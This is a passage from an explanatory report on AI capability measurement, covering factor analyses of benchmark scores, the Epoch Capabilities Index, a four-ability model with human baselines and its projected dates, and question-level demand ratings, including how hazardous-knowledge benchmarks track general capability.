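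Two separate abilities can produce a very large first component. In the earlier invented example, there are two crystallized and two fluid tests, and each loads 0.8 on its own ability. The table shows how much of the variance in the four tests each component captures when the two abilities correlate at 0.5 and at 0.9.

| | Abilities correlate at 0.5 | Abilities correlate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| First component | 57% | 70% |
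| Second component | 25% | 12% |
| Each of the other two | 9% | 9% |

Both columns contain two abilities, but in the 0.9 column the second component captures less than half of the 25 per cent that a single test contributes, so an analyst who followed the common rules for counting components would discard it. The published figure of 75 per cent could therefore come from one ability or from two that developers nearly always improve together.

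### Whether the general factor is model size

Kearns's main objection to the earlier studies is that the general factor they found may reflect model size. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, and a factor analysis that left out age might produce a general factor underlying both. Language models differ in size a thousandfold or more, and larger ones do better on most tests, so size could produce a general factor in the same way.

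The figures that Burnell and colleagues published allow a rough check. Comprehension and reasoning correlate at 0.51, and they correlate with size at 0.70 and 0.51. The standard formula for the correlation that remains among models of equal size gives

(0.51 − 0.70 × 0.51) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.51²)) ≈ 0.25.

About half of the original correlation disappears. With only 29 models, what is left is too small to distinguish from zero.

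Kearns used far more data, with scores for 4,395 models from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. These are multiple-choice tasks such as following a chain of logic, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the tasks shared. Model size predicted scores on this factor moderately well, accounting for 47 per cent of the variation.

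Kearns then let model size influence the factors directly and also rescaled the scores, because a model that guesses on a two-choice task already gets 50 per cent and no model can exceed 100. The rescaling stretches out differences near those limits, where a logistic function would compress them. With both changes, the dominant factor split into two of similar importance and a smaller third. Kearns concluded that the general factor was an illusion produced by model size.

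The thesis's own results don't fully support that conclusion, because the rescaling alone was enough to split the factor.

| | Largest factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, size left out | 72% | 16% |
| Rescaled scores, size left out | 41% | 37% |
| Rescaled scores, size included | 41% | 36% |

Including size improved the fit on two criteria that reward a close fit and penalize complexity, but the versions without size did slightly better on measures of fit alone. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns also predicted how the best models would do on each of the 19 tasks from the other 18. These predictions were more accurate than those from size alone on every task, so the tasks share something that size does not capture.

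Of the factors that emerged from the split, one covers counting and simple parsing, another covers logical deduction, sarcasm and common sense, and the third covers problems with many steps. These don't obviously correspond to crystallized and fluid ability either. Scores on the three factors begin to rise at successively larger model sizes, so the factors may represent levels of difficulty as much as kinds of ability. BIG-Bench Hard also contains few tests of factual knowledge, so it is poorly suited to detecting crystallized ability.

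Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and a wider set of six benchmarks. Their statistical model has a general factor and a separate factor for what is specific to each benchmark, and it controls for who submitted each model and how they had trained it. The general factor remained after these controls and rose strongly with model size. A tenfold increase in the number of weights was associated with a rise of 1.05 units in the general factor.

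The factor specific to MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects, rose by a further 0.52 units for each tenfold increase in model size. The factors for BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, hardly changed (−0.05 and 0.07). Hardy and colleagues take this as evidence that size improves knowledge beyond its general benefit, but has no such extra effect on complex reasoning.

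This is the closest the leaderboard data come to showing that crystallized and fluid ability have different causes, and it agrees with the stronger link between size and comprehension in the 2023 study. But GPQA questions require a good deal of scientific knowledge, so if size had a special effect on knowledge, it should have shown up there too. The MMLU-Pro result was only moderately stable, with a reliability of 0.57, compared with 0.97 for the general factor. Reasoning also improved with size in this sample, but through the general factor, and the analysis doesn't establish whether that factor is one ability or several.

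Release date confounds the correlations between benchmarks, as model size does. Krakauer analysed the scores of 19 models from several companies on five benchmarks, and the first component captured 90 per cent of the variance. It still captured 77 per cent after Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's average improvement over time. Models that were unusually good for their date on one test tended to be unusually good on the others.

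Krakauer also looked at periods separately. The period from September 2024 onwards, when OpenAI's o1 and other models with reasoning training appeared, contained only four models with complete scores, too few for any statistical test. In this period the first component's share fell to 64 per cent, and a second component seemed to separate "depth of search", on hard mathematics and science, from "breadth of recall". This roughly resembles a split between fluid and crystallized ability, and it appeared just when developers began to train reasoning separately, but the breadth side included school arithmetic and programming as well as general knowledge. Haznitrama and colleagues had a far larger sample in 2026 and found no second factor.

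Neither size nor date accounts for all of the correlation between tests. Money could be another common cause, because a richer company can buy better data, hire better engineers and run more reasoning training, and each of these could improve a different ability. Hardy and colleagues found that who contributed a model explained about 9 per cent of the variation in leaderboard scores, more than the model's architecture or type of later training did.

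### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch's post describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much as they do. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. A developer can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, a developer has to improve many abilities separately. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of this work, and the scores still rise together.

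AI has resembled each of these worlds at different times. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained to predict text from the web overtook specialized systems on one language task after another, without being trained specifically for those tasks.

A simple equation shows why scores alone cannot settle the matter. Suppose that a model's score on any test is

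score = a + b × G + noise,

where a reflects how easy the test is, b is its loading, and G is a number that belongs to the model. In the deep world, G is the model's general ability. In the contingent world, G is how much its developer spent on training, divided among the separate abilities in the usual proportions. The equation is the same in both cases, and so are the correlations, the factors and the share of variance that each factor explains. The two worlds differ only in what would happen if a developer did something unusual, such as spending the entire budget on one ability. In the deep world every score would rise, and in the contingent world only some would.

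Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and multi-step tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, according to Epoch, since it would be wasteful if improvement in one area spread freely to the rest. But it isn't conclusive, because companies might pay for such data even if it also improved other abilities. Hardy and colleagues report a case in which training seems to have moved two scores in opposite directions. Models trained to follow instructions did much better on the factor for an instruction-following test and worse on the factor for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, though the second effect was not very reliable.

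The two worlds are extremes, and the distinction between crystallized and fluid ability lies between them. Knowledge and reasoning could be two deep abilities that each improve performance in many fields but need different kinds of training. Developers who pay for both kinds of training would produce models whose scores have a single dominant factor, as in the right-hand column of the table of components.

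To test the deep explanation, Epoch proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure that no model has trained on it, and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. Benchmarks also attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which creates a selection effect.

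Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, a standard test of fluid ability in which the solver completes a pattern of shapes. Scores on the version with images barely correlated with the models' average on conventional benchmarks (0.09), but correlated strongly with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract puzzles (0.87).

These results suggest a fluid factor that ordinary benchmarks miss, but the samples are small. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, and the ARC-AGI-2 figure is based on only six models. The models also did worse with images than with text on all three of the study's tests, and their written reasoning sometimes described visual features that were not there. The image scores may therefore measure vision more than reasoning.

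Which explanation is right matters considerably for dangerous capabilities. If the deep explanation is right, a company that tries only to make a model better at programming will also make it better at designing viruses. If the contingent explanation is right, a model gains that ability when developers train it for that or for something close to it, and they can choose not to.

### Hazardous knowledge and general capability

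In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated which safety benchmarks measure something other than general capability. They calculated a capability score for 26 chat models from the first component of their scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which captured about 71 per cent of the variance in those scores. They then correlated the capability score with the models' results on a range of safety tests.

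One of these was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause harm. Its published correlations with general capability are −0.88 for biology, −0.81 for chemistry and −0.86 for cybersecurity. They are negative because Ren and colleagues reversed the scoring, so that a model with more hazardous knowledge gets a lower safety score. More capable models had considerably more hazardous knowledge. The correlations with the computing power used in training were about as strong.

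Some safety tests hardly followed general capability. A model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards, correlated with capability at between −0.28 and −0.43. Hazardous knowledge, which WMDP measures, behaves much more like an ordinary academic subject. A developer that improves a model in the usual way should expect its WMDP score to rise, even if it doesn't intend this.

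The correlation doesn't show whether knowledge or reasoning is responsible. WMDP mainly tests knowledge, but a model can sometimes work out the answer to a multiple-choice question by reasoning or by eliminating wrong options. More capable models know more and reason better, so tests that needed only recall, only reasoning or both could all correlate with capability at around 0.85. WMDP also provides little evidence about the capability that would worry people most, inventing a new weapon, because its questions have answers that somebody already knows.

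### What correlation between models can establish

Strong correlations are useful for some forecasts. If developers keep improving models in the same way, a rise in general capability is good evidence that a particular capability has risen too, whatever explains the correlation. Extending the trend in general capability is therefore a reasonable way to estimate roughly how much hazardous knowledge next year's models will have.

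The same correlations are a much weaker guide to differences between models of the same generation. Epoch AI cautions that a wide spread of release dates inflates correlations, because a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test. Suppose that each score is the sum of a common trend, with a standard deviation of 2 across all models, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Two tests would then correlate at 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Among models released within a few months of each other, the trend might have a standard deviation of only 0.5, and the correlation would fall to 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2. An evaluator deciding whether a new model is more dangerous than its contemporary rivals would therefore learn little from their general scores.

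Correlations also cannot show that two abilities have the same cause. If knowledge and reasoning scores had been unrelated across models, that would have been strong evidence against a single ability. The high correlations researchers found are much weaker evidence for one, because controlling for size and date leaves other shared causes, such as the quality of a developer's data, that nobody outside the company can measure.

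Separating the causes requires changing one and holding the rest fixed, which developers rarely do in normal development. Forecasts from general capability are most likely to fail for models trained in unusual ways. For example, if a small group trained a modest model intensively on virology, the model might have far more hazardous knowledge than its general score suggests, and a correlation calculated from ordinary chat models would not reveal this.

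## A four-ability model with human baselines, and its forecasts

AI models have such similar strengths and weaknesses that their scores don't clearly show which abilities can vary independently. People have a different balance of strengths, so including their scores helps separate those abilities statistically. In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, published a statistical model that uses such scores. The lab started with the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general capability on a single scale, and added scores from nine groups of people. It then replaced the single scale with four and projected when AI will overtake each group on them.

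### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful only for a short time, because a test that separates this year's models well may give nearly all of next year's close to full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links many benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same tests. It uses an item response model, a statistical model that predicts a score from the test-taker's ability and the test's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

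score = s(α × (C − D)),

where s is the logistic function, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI chose the units so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

The table compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI is ARC Prize's first set of abstract puzzles.

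| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Going from 20 to 80 per cent takes (2 × ln 4)/α points, which is about 35 on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability better, but over a narrower range of the scale.

A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores, without using release dates or computing power. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent, because scores near 0 or 100 per cent give little information about how good a model is. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in November 2026, at 174.

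The index could miss a dangerous model because, as Epoch AI notes, a highly specialized model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its field. Epoch AI publishes a separate cybersecurity index, which uses many benchmarks that the general one leaves out.

### Why one scale fails

Every slope in Epoch AI's formula is positive, so the formula predicts that a test-taker with more capability than another will score higher on every benchmark. Noise can reverse the order on a few tests, but the formula cannot represent two test-takers who are each much better than the other at a different kind of test.

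People and models differ in this way. Science and engineering graduates score 98 per cent on ARC-AGI. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, people who have or are pursuing a doctorate in another field score 22 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. Many models have done well on GPQA and badly on ARC-AGI.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab met this problem when it first put people on Epoch AI's scale, in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*. When it used all 38 benchmarks, average people ranked as more capable than experts with doctorates, partly because data were missing. The average people were mostly online workers who had taken common-sense tests, which people find easy and models find hard, while the experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. When the lab assumed that experts would score 100 per cent wherever average people scored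 above 90 per cent, most of the expert groups moved above the average people, who still ranked implausibly high.

For its main analysis, the lab removed eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI, which put the groups in the expected order. On this reduced scale, models passed domain experts in May 2025 and would pass top performers, such as the best entrant on a test, around October 2027. These dates apply only to technical and scientific questions, because the removed benchmarks include some of those that come closest to measuring fluid ability.

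### The formula with four abilities

The September model keeps all the benchmarks. It gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark four positive loadings, a₁ to a₄. The expected score is

score = g + (1 − g) × s(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d),

where d is the difficulty and g is the guessing floor, the score that random guessing would earn. On a four-option exam, g is 0.25.

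Here is an example with invented numbers, in which only two of the abilities matter. An AI model has a fluid ability of 0 and a science ability of 2. A person has a fluid ability of 2 and a science ability of 0.5.

A four-option science exam has loadings of 0.5 on fluid ability and 1.5 on science, and a difficulty of 2. For the AI model, the sum in brackets is 0.5 × 0 + 1.5 × 2 − 2 = 1. Since s(1) is 0.73, the expected score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or 0.80. For the person, the sum is −0.25 and the expected score is 0.58.

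A puzzle test has no guessing floor, a loading of 2 on fluid ability and 0.25 on science, and again a difficulty of 2. The AI model's sum is −1.5, which gives an expected score of 0.18, and the person's is 2.125, which gives 0.89. The AI model scores higher on the exam and the person scores higher on the puzzles, a result that Epoch AI's formula cannot produce.

The formula adds the four terms, so it treats every benchmark as compensatory. If the AI model's science ability rose to 8, the formula would predict that it solves half the puzzles even with no fluid ability. That may be reasonable for a test with a few knowledge-heavy puzzles, but it is strange for ARC-AGI.

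### What the four axes measure

The statistical program produces four unnamed columns of numbers, one for each axis. The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that load almost entirely on it.

| Axis | Some of the benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP biology and chemistry, GPQA science questions, FrontierMath |
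| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ, the AI2 science quiz also called ARC |

In VPCT, a model sees a picture of a ball above some ramps and predicts where the ball will land. In the agentic benchmarks, a model does a long task, such as changing a large program, instead of answering a question. The agentic axis somewhat resembles Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component.

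The second axis matters most for weapons, because the WMDP tests of hazardous biology and chemistry help to define it. It seems to mix crystallized and fluid ability, because FrontierMath also helps to define it. FrontierMath's research-grade problems can take experts hours of work together, and nobody could answer them by recalling facts. If the model had separated the two abilities, with fluid ability on the first axis and crystallized ability on the second, FrontierMath should have ended up nearer the puzzles and further from WMDP.

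One possible reason it didn't is that advanced mathematics requires a lot of learned technique as well as reasoning. Another is that developers may have improved models' hazardous knowledge and mathematical reasoning together. Whatever the reason, a higher position on this axis could mean that a model recalls more about pathogens, reasons better about difficult science, or both.

The fluid axis is also not a pure measure of fluid ability. The lab had earlier removed eight benchmarks, including ARC-AGI and VPCT, because they were easy for people and hard for models. When the data include people, such benchmarks will tend to group on an axis where people score high and models score low, whatever ability they require. VPCT depends on seeing a picture accurately, so a model that reasons well could still score low on it. Every version the lab reports includes people, so it is unclear whether the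 same axis would appear among models alone.

The fourth axis is of little use for judging current AI. Models from 2024 and earlier already scored around 90 per cent on most of the tests that define it, and nobody has run these tests on the leading models since. People rank above models on this axis only because the comparison is with old models.

### Experts and models on hazardous knowledge

On the three tests below, the experts had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field.

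| | Domain experts | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 0.605 | 0.875 |
| WMDP chemistry | 0.433 | 0.809 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.812 | 0.946 |

WMDP questions have four options, so random guessing makes the gap look smaller than it is. If a test-taker either knows an answer or guesses at random, the share of answers known is (score − 0.25)/0.75. By this estimate, the experts knew 47 per cent of the biology answers and 24 per cent of the chemistry answers, while the best models knew 83 and 75 per cent.

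The lab attributes chemists' low scores on a chemistry test to specialization, because these benchmarks test recall across a whole field. A chemist who knows 90 per cent of the answers in a speciality that makes up a fifth of the test, and guesses everywhere else, would score 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.38. That chemist would still be an excellent person to consult on the speciality, and a weapons project could recruit them for the part of the work that needs it. Beating the average expert across the whole test is therefore a much weaker achievement than matching each expert in their own area, let alone doing what the expert can do in a laboratory.

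According to the lab, every model since 2023 has been above the human baselines on the second axis. If overtaking experts on this axis marked the arrival of dangerous capability, even the weak models of 2023 would have been dangerous. Passing the baselines also doesn't distinguish those models from the far more capable ones of 2026, so the second axis cannot date the arrival of danger by itself. It can still matter in combination with other abilities. If a project requires hazardous knowledge, novel reasoning and long stretches of independent work, and models have had enough hazardous knowledge for years, when they can carry out the project depends on the other two.

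### The projected dates

The lab fitted its model by Bayesian methods, which produce many plausible sets of abilities instead of one best estimate. For each set, it tracked the highest ability any AI model had reached over time, extended that trend at its pace over the latest year and a half, and noted when the trend would reach each human group's level. The table gives the central results.

| Axis | Best models at the end of August 2026 | Projection |
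|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Probably above average people and about level with skilled generalists | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Agentic capabilities | Reaching skilled generalists | Committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above all nine human groups, with probabilities of 0.85 to 0.95 | None left to pass |

A skilled generalist is someone with an advanced education in a different field. A committee's score comes from its members voting or working together. The lab made no forecast for older question answering.

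The lab's earlier version used a single scale, on which AI passed domain experts in May 2025. The newer version uses several scales, and on these AI had passed experts in science by 2023 and is projected to pass them in fluid intelligence in 2027. If the newer projections are right, a forecaster who used the single date for a danger that depends mostly on fluid ability would expect it about two years too early.

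The lab's 95 per cent intervals add several years to most of the projections, with the latest dates near 2035. These intervals don't account for the possibility that the lab's assumptions are wrong.

### How much the dates depend on assumptions

Only 6 per cent of the cells in the lab's table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score. The average test-taker has about six scores, and the program has to estimate four abilities from them.

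Sparse data make an old problem of factor analysis worse. Briggs explains in *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt* that an analyst can rotate the axes of such a model without changing any predicted score. For example, a test-taker with abilities (3, 1) on a benchmark with loadings (1, 0) has a sum of 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. After a 45-degree rotation, the abilities become (2.83, −1.41) and the loadings (0.71, −0.71), but the sum is still 3. The lab rules out this rotation by requiring positive loadings, but others remain possible.

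When the lab first ran its program, some runs produced one set of axes and others produced another. The lab then added two assumptions about order. The first is that better-qualified people have at least as much of every ability, so a domain expert is at least equal to a skilled generalist, and a committee to any one of its members. The second is that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last, and by more when the gap between releases is longer. The program could override the second assumption if the scores contradicted it. All the runs found the same axes only when the lab used both assumptions.

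The lab also checked how well each version predicted scores it had held back. The table shows how much worse each version's predictions were than the final model's, measured in log probability.

| Version | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| One axis | 1,000 |
| Three axes, both assumptions | 191 |
| Four axes, human ordering only | 109 |
| Four axes, neither assumption | 107 |

Four axes predict far better than one, even without the extra assumptions, which is good evidence that the scores contain more than one dimension. The assumption about people did not improve the predictions. It helps to choose between solutions that fit equally well, so the data provide little check on whether it is right. The assumption about model families improved the predictions, but it also raises newer models' estimates on axes where they have few scores, and the forecasts extend that rise.

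Even the final version gave different results across its ten runs. Six runs produced the dates above. The other four found the same axes and fit the scores equally well, but placed the people differently. In those four runs, the best models are still below average people in fluid intelligence and are about to pass every human group on the agentic axis. The six-to-four split does not give the published dates a 60 per cent probability, because a run's result can depend on its starting point. Only the science axis looks much the same in both groups of runs.

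The disagreement is understandable because few people have taken the relevant tests. The lab's list of human scores has none for domain experts or top performers on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT, the three tests that best define the fluid axis. Experts are placed on that axis using other tests that depend partly on fluid ability, and by assuming that they are at least as good as skilled generalists. Some of the groups are also tiny. The average person's score on VPCT comes from three volunteers, and the skilled generalist's score on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, comes from one doctoral student who does not especially like mathematics. The three tests that define the agentic axis have no human scores. The projection that models will pass experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 is therefore much less secure than the finding that they already beat experts on WMDP, which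 real experts took.

The formula's shape is another assumption. The lab tried a conjunctive version, but the program did not converge on stable values. A mixed version converged only under heavy constraints and predicted worse. Most benchmarks may be compensatory, or the data may be too sparse to fit the more demanding formula. The lab also used one average score per benchmark, which hides how abilities combine on individual questions. If half the questions on a test need only knowledge and the rest need both knowledge and reasoning, more knowledge will raise the average even though knowledge alone can't solve the second half. So the failure of the conjunctive version is no reason to think that building a weapon is compensatory.

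Finally, the projections assume that progress will continue in a straight line, but whether progress looks straight depends on the choice of scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the intervals on Epoch AI's index come from the logistic function, which Epoch AI uses by convention, and that other functions can fit the scores as well. The lab's four scales rely on the same function. Suppose the best models score 1, 2 and 3 in three successive years and experts score 5. A straight line reaches the experts' score in two more years. Squaring every score keeps the test-takers in the same order, but the models now score 1, 4 and 9 and the experts score 25. At the latest pace of 5 a year, the line takes 3.2 years to reach the experts. According to the essay, such measures usually rank models correctly, but equal steps on the scale shouldn't be treated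 as equal gains in capability, as a projected date requires.

### The fluid forecast after September

Scores published since the forecast suggest that fluid ability has improved faster than the lab projected. ARC Prize reported GPT-6 Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 on 3 September, only days after the lab wrote up its forecast. But ARC-AGI-3's interactive games are not among the tests that define the lab's fluid axis.

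*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the annual competition on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test, scored 91.25 per cent in December, up from 24.03 per cent a year earlier. The average person in the lab's data scores 60 per cent. Competitors can build a system specifically for these puzzles, and it need not be good at anything else. The result is therefore stronger evidence that software can solve the puzzles than it is of how well general-purpose models now perform.

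If anything, these results make the lab's spring 2027 date look late. They cannot show that models have passed experts, because no expert group has a score on ARC-AGI-2. The lab also lists a human panel on that test at 99.9 per cent, counting a puzzle as solved if at least two members solved it. Near the top of a test, the estimated ability depends heavily on how the analyst treats an almost perfect score. Epoch AI replaces a score of 100 per cent with 99.9 before fitting its index. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9 per cent would put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99 per cent would put it only 22 points above. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) describes the same problem. As models approach full marks on the puzzles, dating when they overtake the best human reasoners will require harder tests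 that experts have also taken.

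## Tests that try to measure each ability separately

The factor studies and the four-ability model inferred abilities from scores, which made it hard to separate abilities that developers usually improve together. Other researchers focus on the tests themselves. Some rate how much knowledge and reasoning each question demands, some give models the kinds of tests psychologists use to tell the abilities apart in people, and others write puzzles for which knowledge should be almost useless.

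### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, describe ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that uses 18 scales. Eleven cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The other two, volume and atypicality, reflect what makes a question harder without demanding more ability. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to answer, and atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have already appeared in a textbook, in a test or on the internet.

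Each scale has a rubric that describes the levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more and gives three example questions for each level. To make the levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues used the rule of thumb that about one person in ten can answer a level 2 question and about one in a thousand can answer a level 4 question. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 run roughly from elementary school to graduate school.

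One example is the Sally–Anne test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A logic problem about which As are Bs and which Bs are Cs might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. As a check, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 by hand and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with theirs at 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. The test would have been stronger if the raters had not helped develop the method.

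A benchmark's demand profile combines the ratings of its questions and can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. One small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, took four tests that supposedly measure mathematical reasoning. It scored 90.5 per cent on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), 61.8 on the easier half of OlymMATH (olympiad problems), 59.1 on GPQA and 13.3 on the harder half of OlymMATH. The model did slightly worse on GPQA than on the easier olympiad problems, even though GPQA demands less reasoning, because GPQA demands much more scientific knowledge.

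### Benchmarks that measure something else

Zhou and colleagues also compared the abilities each benchmark's creators claim to measure with those its questions require. They called a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its questions averaged at least level 2 on that scale and varied enough to include easy and hard ones (a standard deviation of at least 1). They called it specific if its questions averaged below level 2 on every other ability. None of the 20 benchmarks was both sensitive and specific. The table lists some of the mismatches.

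| Benchmark | What its creators claim to measure | What it is sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Applied and social science knowledge |
| LSAT (law school admission) | Analytical and logical reasoning, reading | Everyday and social science knowledge |
| MedCalcBench | Medical knowledge and calculation | Finding details in a text |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | Applied science knowledge |

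A model could therefore improve on two "reasoning" tests by learning more facts. This weakens any study that sorts benchmarks into knowledge and reasoning by their names, including some of the factor studies.

The criteria for sensitivity are strict, however. A test on which every question required logical reasoning at level 3 would not count as sensitive to it, because the level never varies. ChemLLMBench, a set of chemistry tasks, requires a lot of natural science knowledge but doesn't count as sensitive to it. The table therefore shows only that a low score on the law school test might have a cause other than weak logical reasoning, and the test may still require logic.

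### Knowledge, reasoning and model size

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale by plotting how often it succeeds at each level of demand and fitting a logistic curve. Its ability is the level at which it would answer half the questions correctly. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge. The researchers exclude any question that rates higher on another scale than on the one being measured, so that other demands interfere less. For natural science, this left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions.

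The model answered 62 per cent of those questions correctly. If the benchmark had contained many more of the hardest ones, the model's accuracy would have fallen below 40 per cent, but its estimated ability would have stayed at 4.3. Unlike a factor, the estimate also doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample. So in principle, ADeLe can measure knowledge and reasoning separately even if the two have risen together in every model so far.

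Zhou and colleagues calculated ability profiles for 15 models from 2025 or earlier. Knowledge rose mostly with model size. Models with reasoning training, such as OpenAI's o1, scored higher on logical and quantitative reasoning, abstraction, and understanding other minds. Some of these gains appeared even in a reasoning model with only 7 billion weights. Hardy and colleagues had found signs of a special link between size and knowledge in leaderboard scores, but these profiles are clearer evidence that crystallized and fluid ability come from different parts of a model's development.

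The study still doesn't compare the same model before and after reasoning training. The small reasoning models were built on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, but the sample doesn't include Qwen-2.5 itself. The reasoning models could also write up to 16,384 tokens (pieces of text) per answer, while the others had to stop at 2,000. Zhou and colleagues asked the other models to work step by step too, but some of the difference may come from the higher token limit.

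The separation of abilities is also incomplete. A question that rates 4 on both natural science and logical reasoning counts towards both abilities, and a model might fail it for lack of either. Two pairs of scales correlate above 0.8 across the questions, one of them being abstraction and logical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it would help to have more questions that demand a lot of one ability and little of any other.

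Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, replaced the rule of thumb behind the levels with data on people. They took questions from international school tests and open cognitive tests, along with the share of test-takers who answered each one correctly, and asked a language model to estimate the share for the whole world's population. On the recalibrated scales, current models rank higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. That fits the "mostly crystallized" hypothesis, but the result depends on a language model's guesses about how billions of people who never took the tests would do.

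### Predicting success on new questions

If demand ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which ones a model will get wrong. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program for each model, using only the ratings and a measure of how easy each question's answer is to guess. They then paired questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, and measured how often the program had given the first a higher chance of success. Random predictions would score 0.5 and perfect ones 1.

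| | Program using demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model reading the questions |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | about the same |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |

On entirely new benchmarks, the program scored 0.75. This is the most relevant figure for forecasting danger, because a real weapons project will resemble existing benchmarks even less than those benchmarks resemble one another. Predictions at this level are useful but far from reliable. Good predictions also show only that the ratings as a whole are informative. The program could make them even if knowledge and reasoning were one ability, because it also uses a question's length and how easy it is to guess.

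In a 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with an ability profile of 1, 2, 4 and 2. It will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low and its surplus in the third doesn't help. This assumes that the system must meet every demand, whereas the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's formula would let the surplus make up for the shortage. The prediction program can learn either pattern from the data, so its accuracy doesn't show which is right.

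### Giving models human intelligence tests

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use human psychology more directly. They define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide this into ten abilities based on CHC theory, each worth 10 points. General knowledge covers common sense, science, social science, history and culture. On-the-spot reasoning, which corresponds to fluid ability, covers deduction, induction, planning, understanding other minds, and working out an unstated rule from feedback.

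| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| All ten abilities (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

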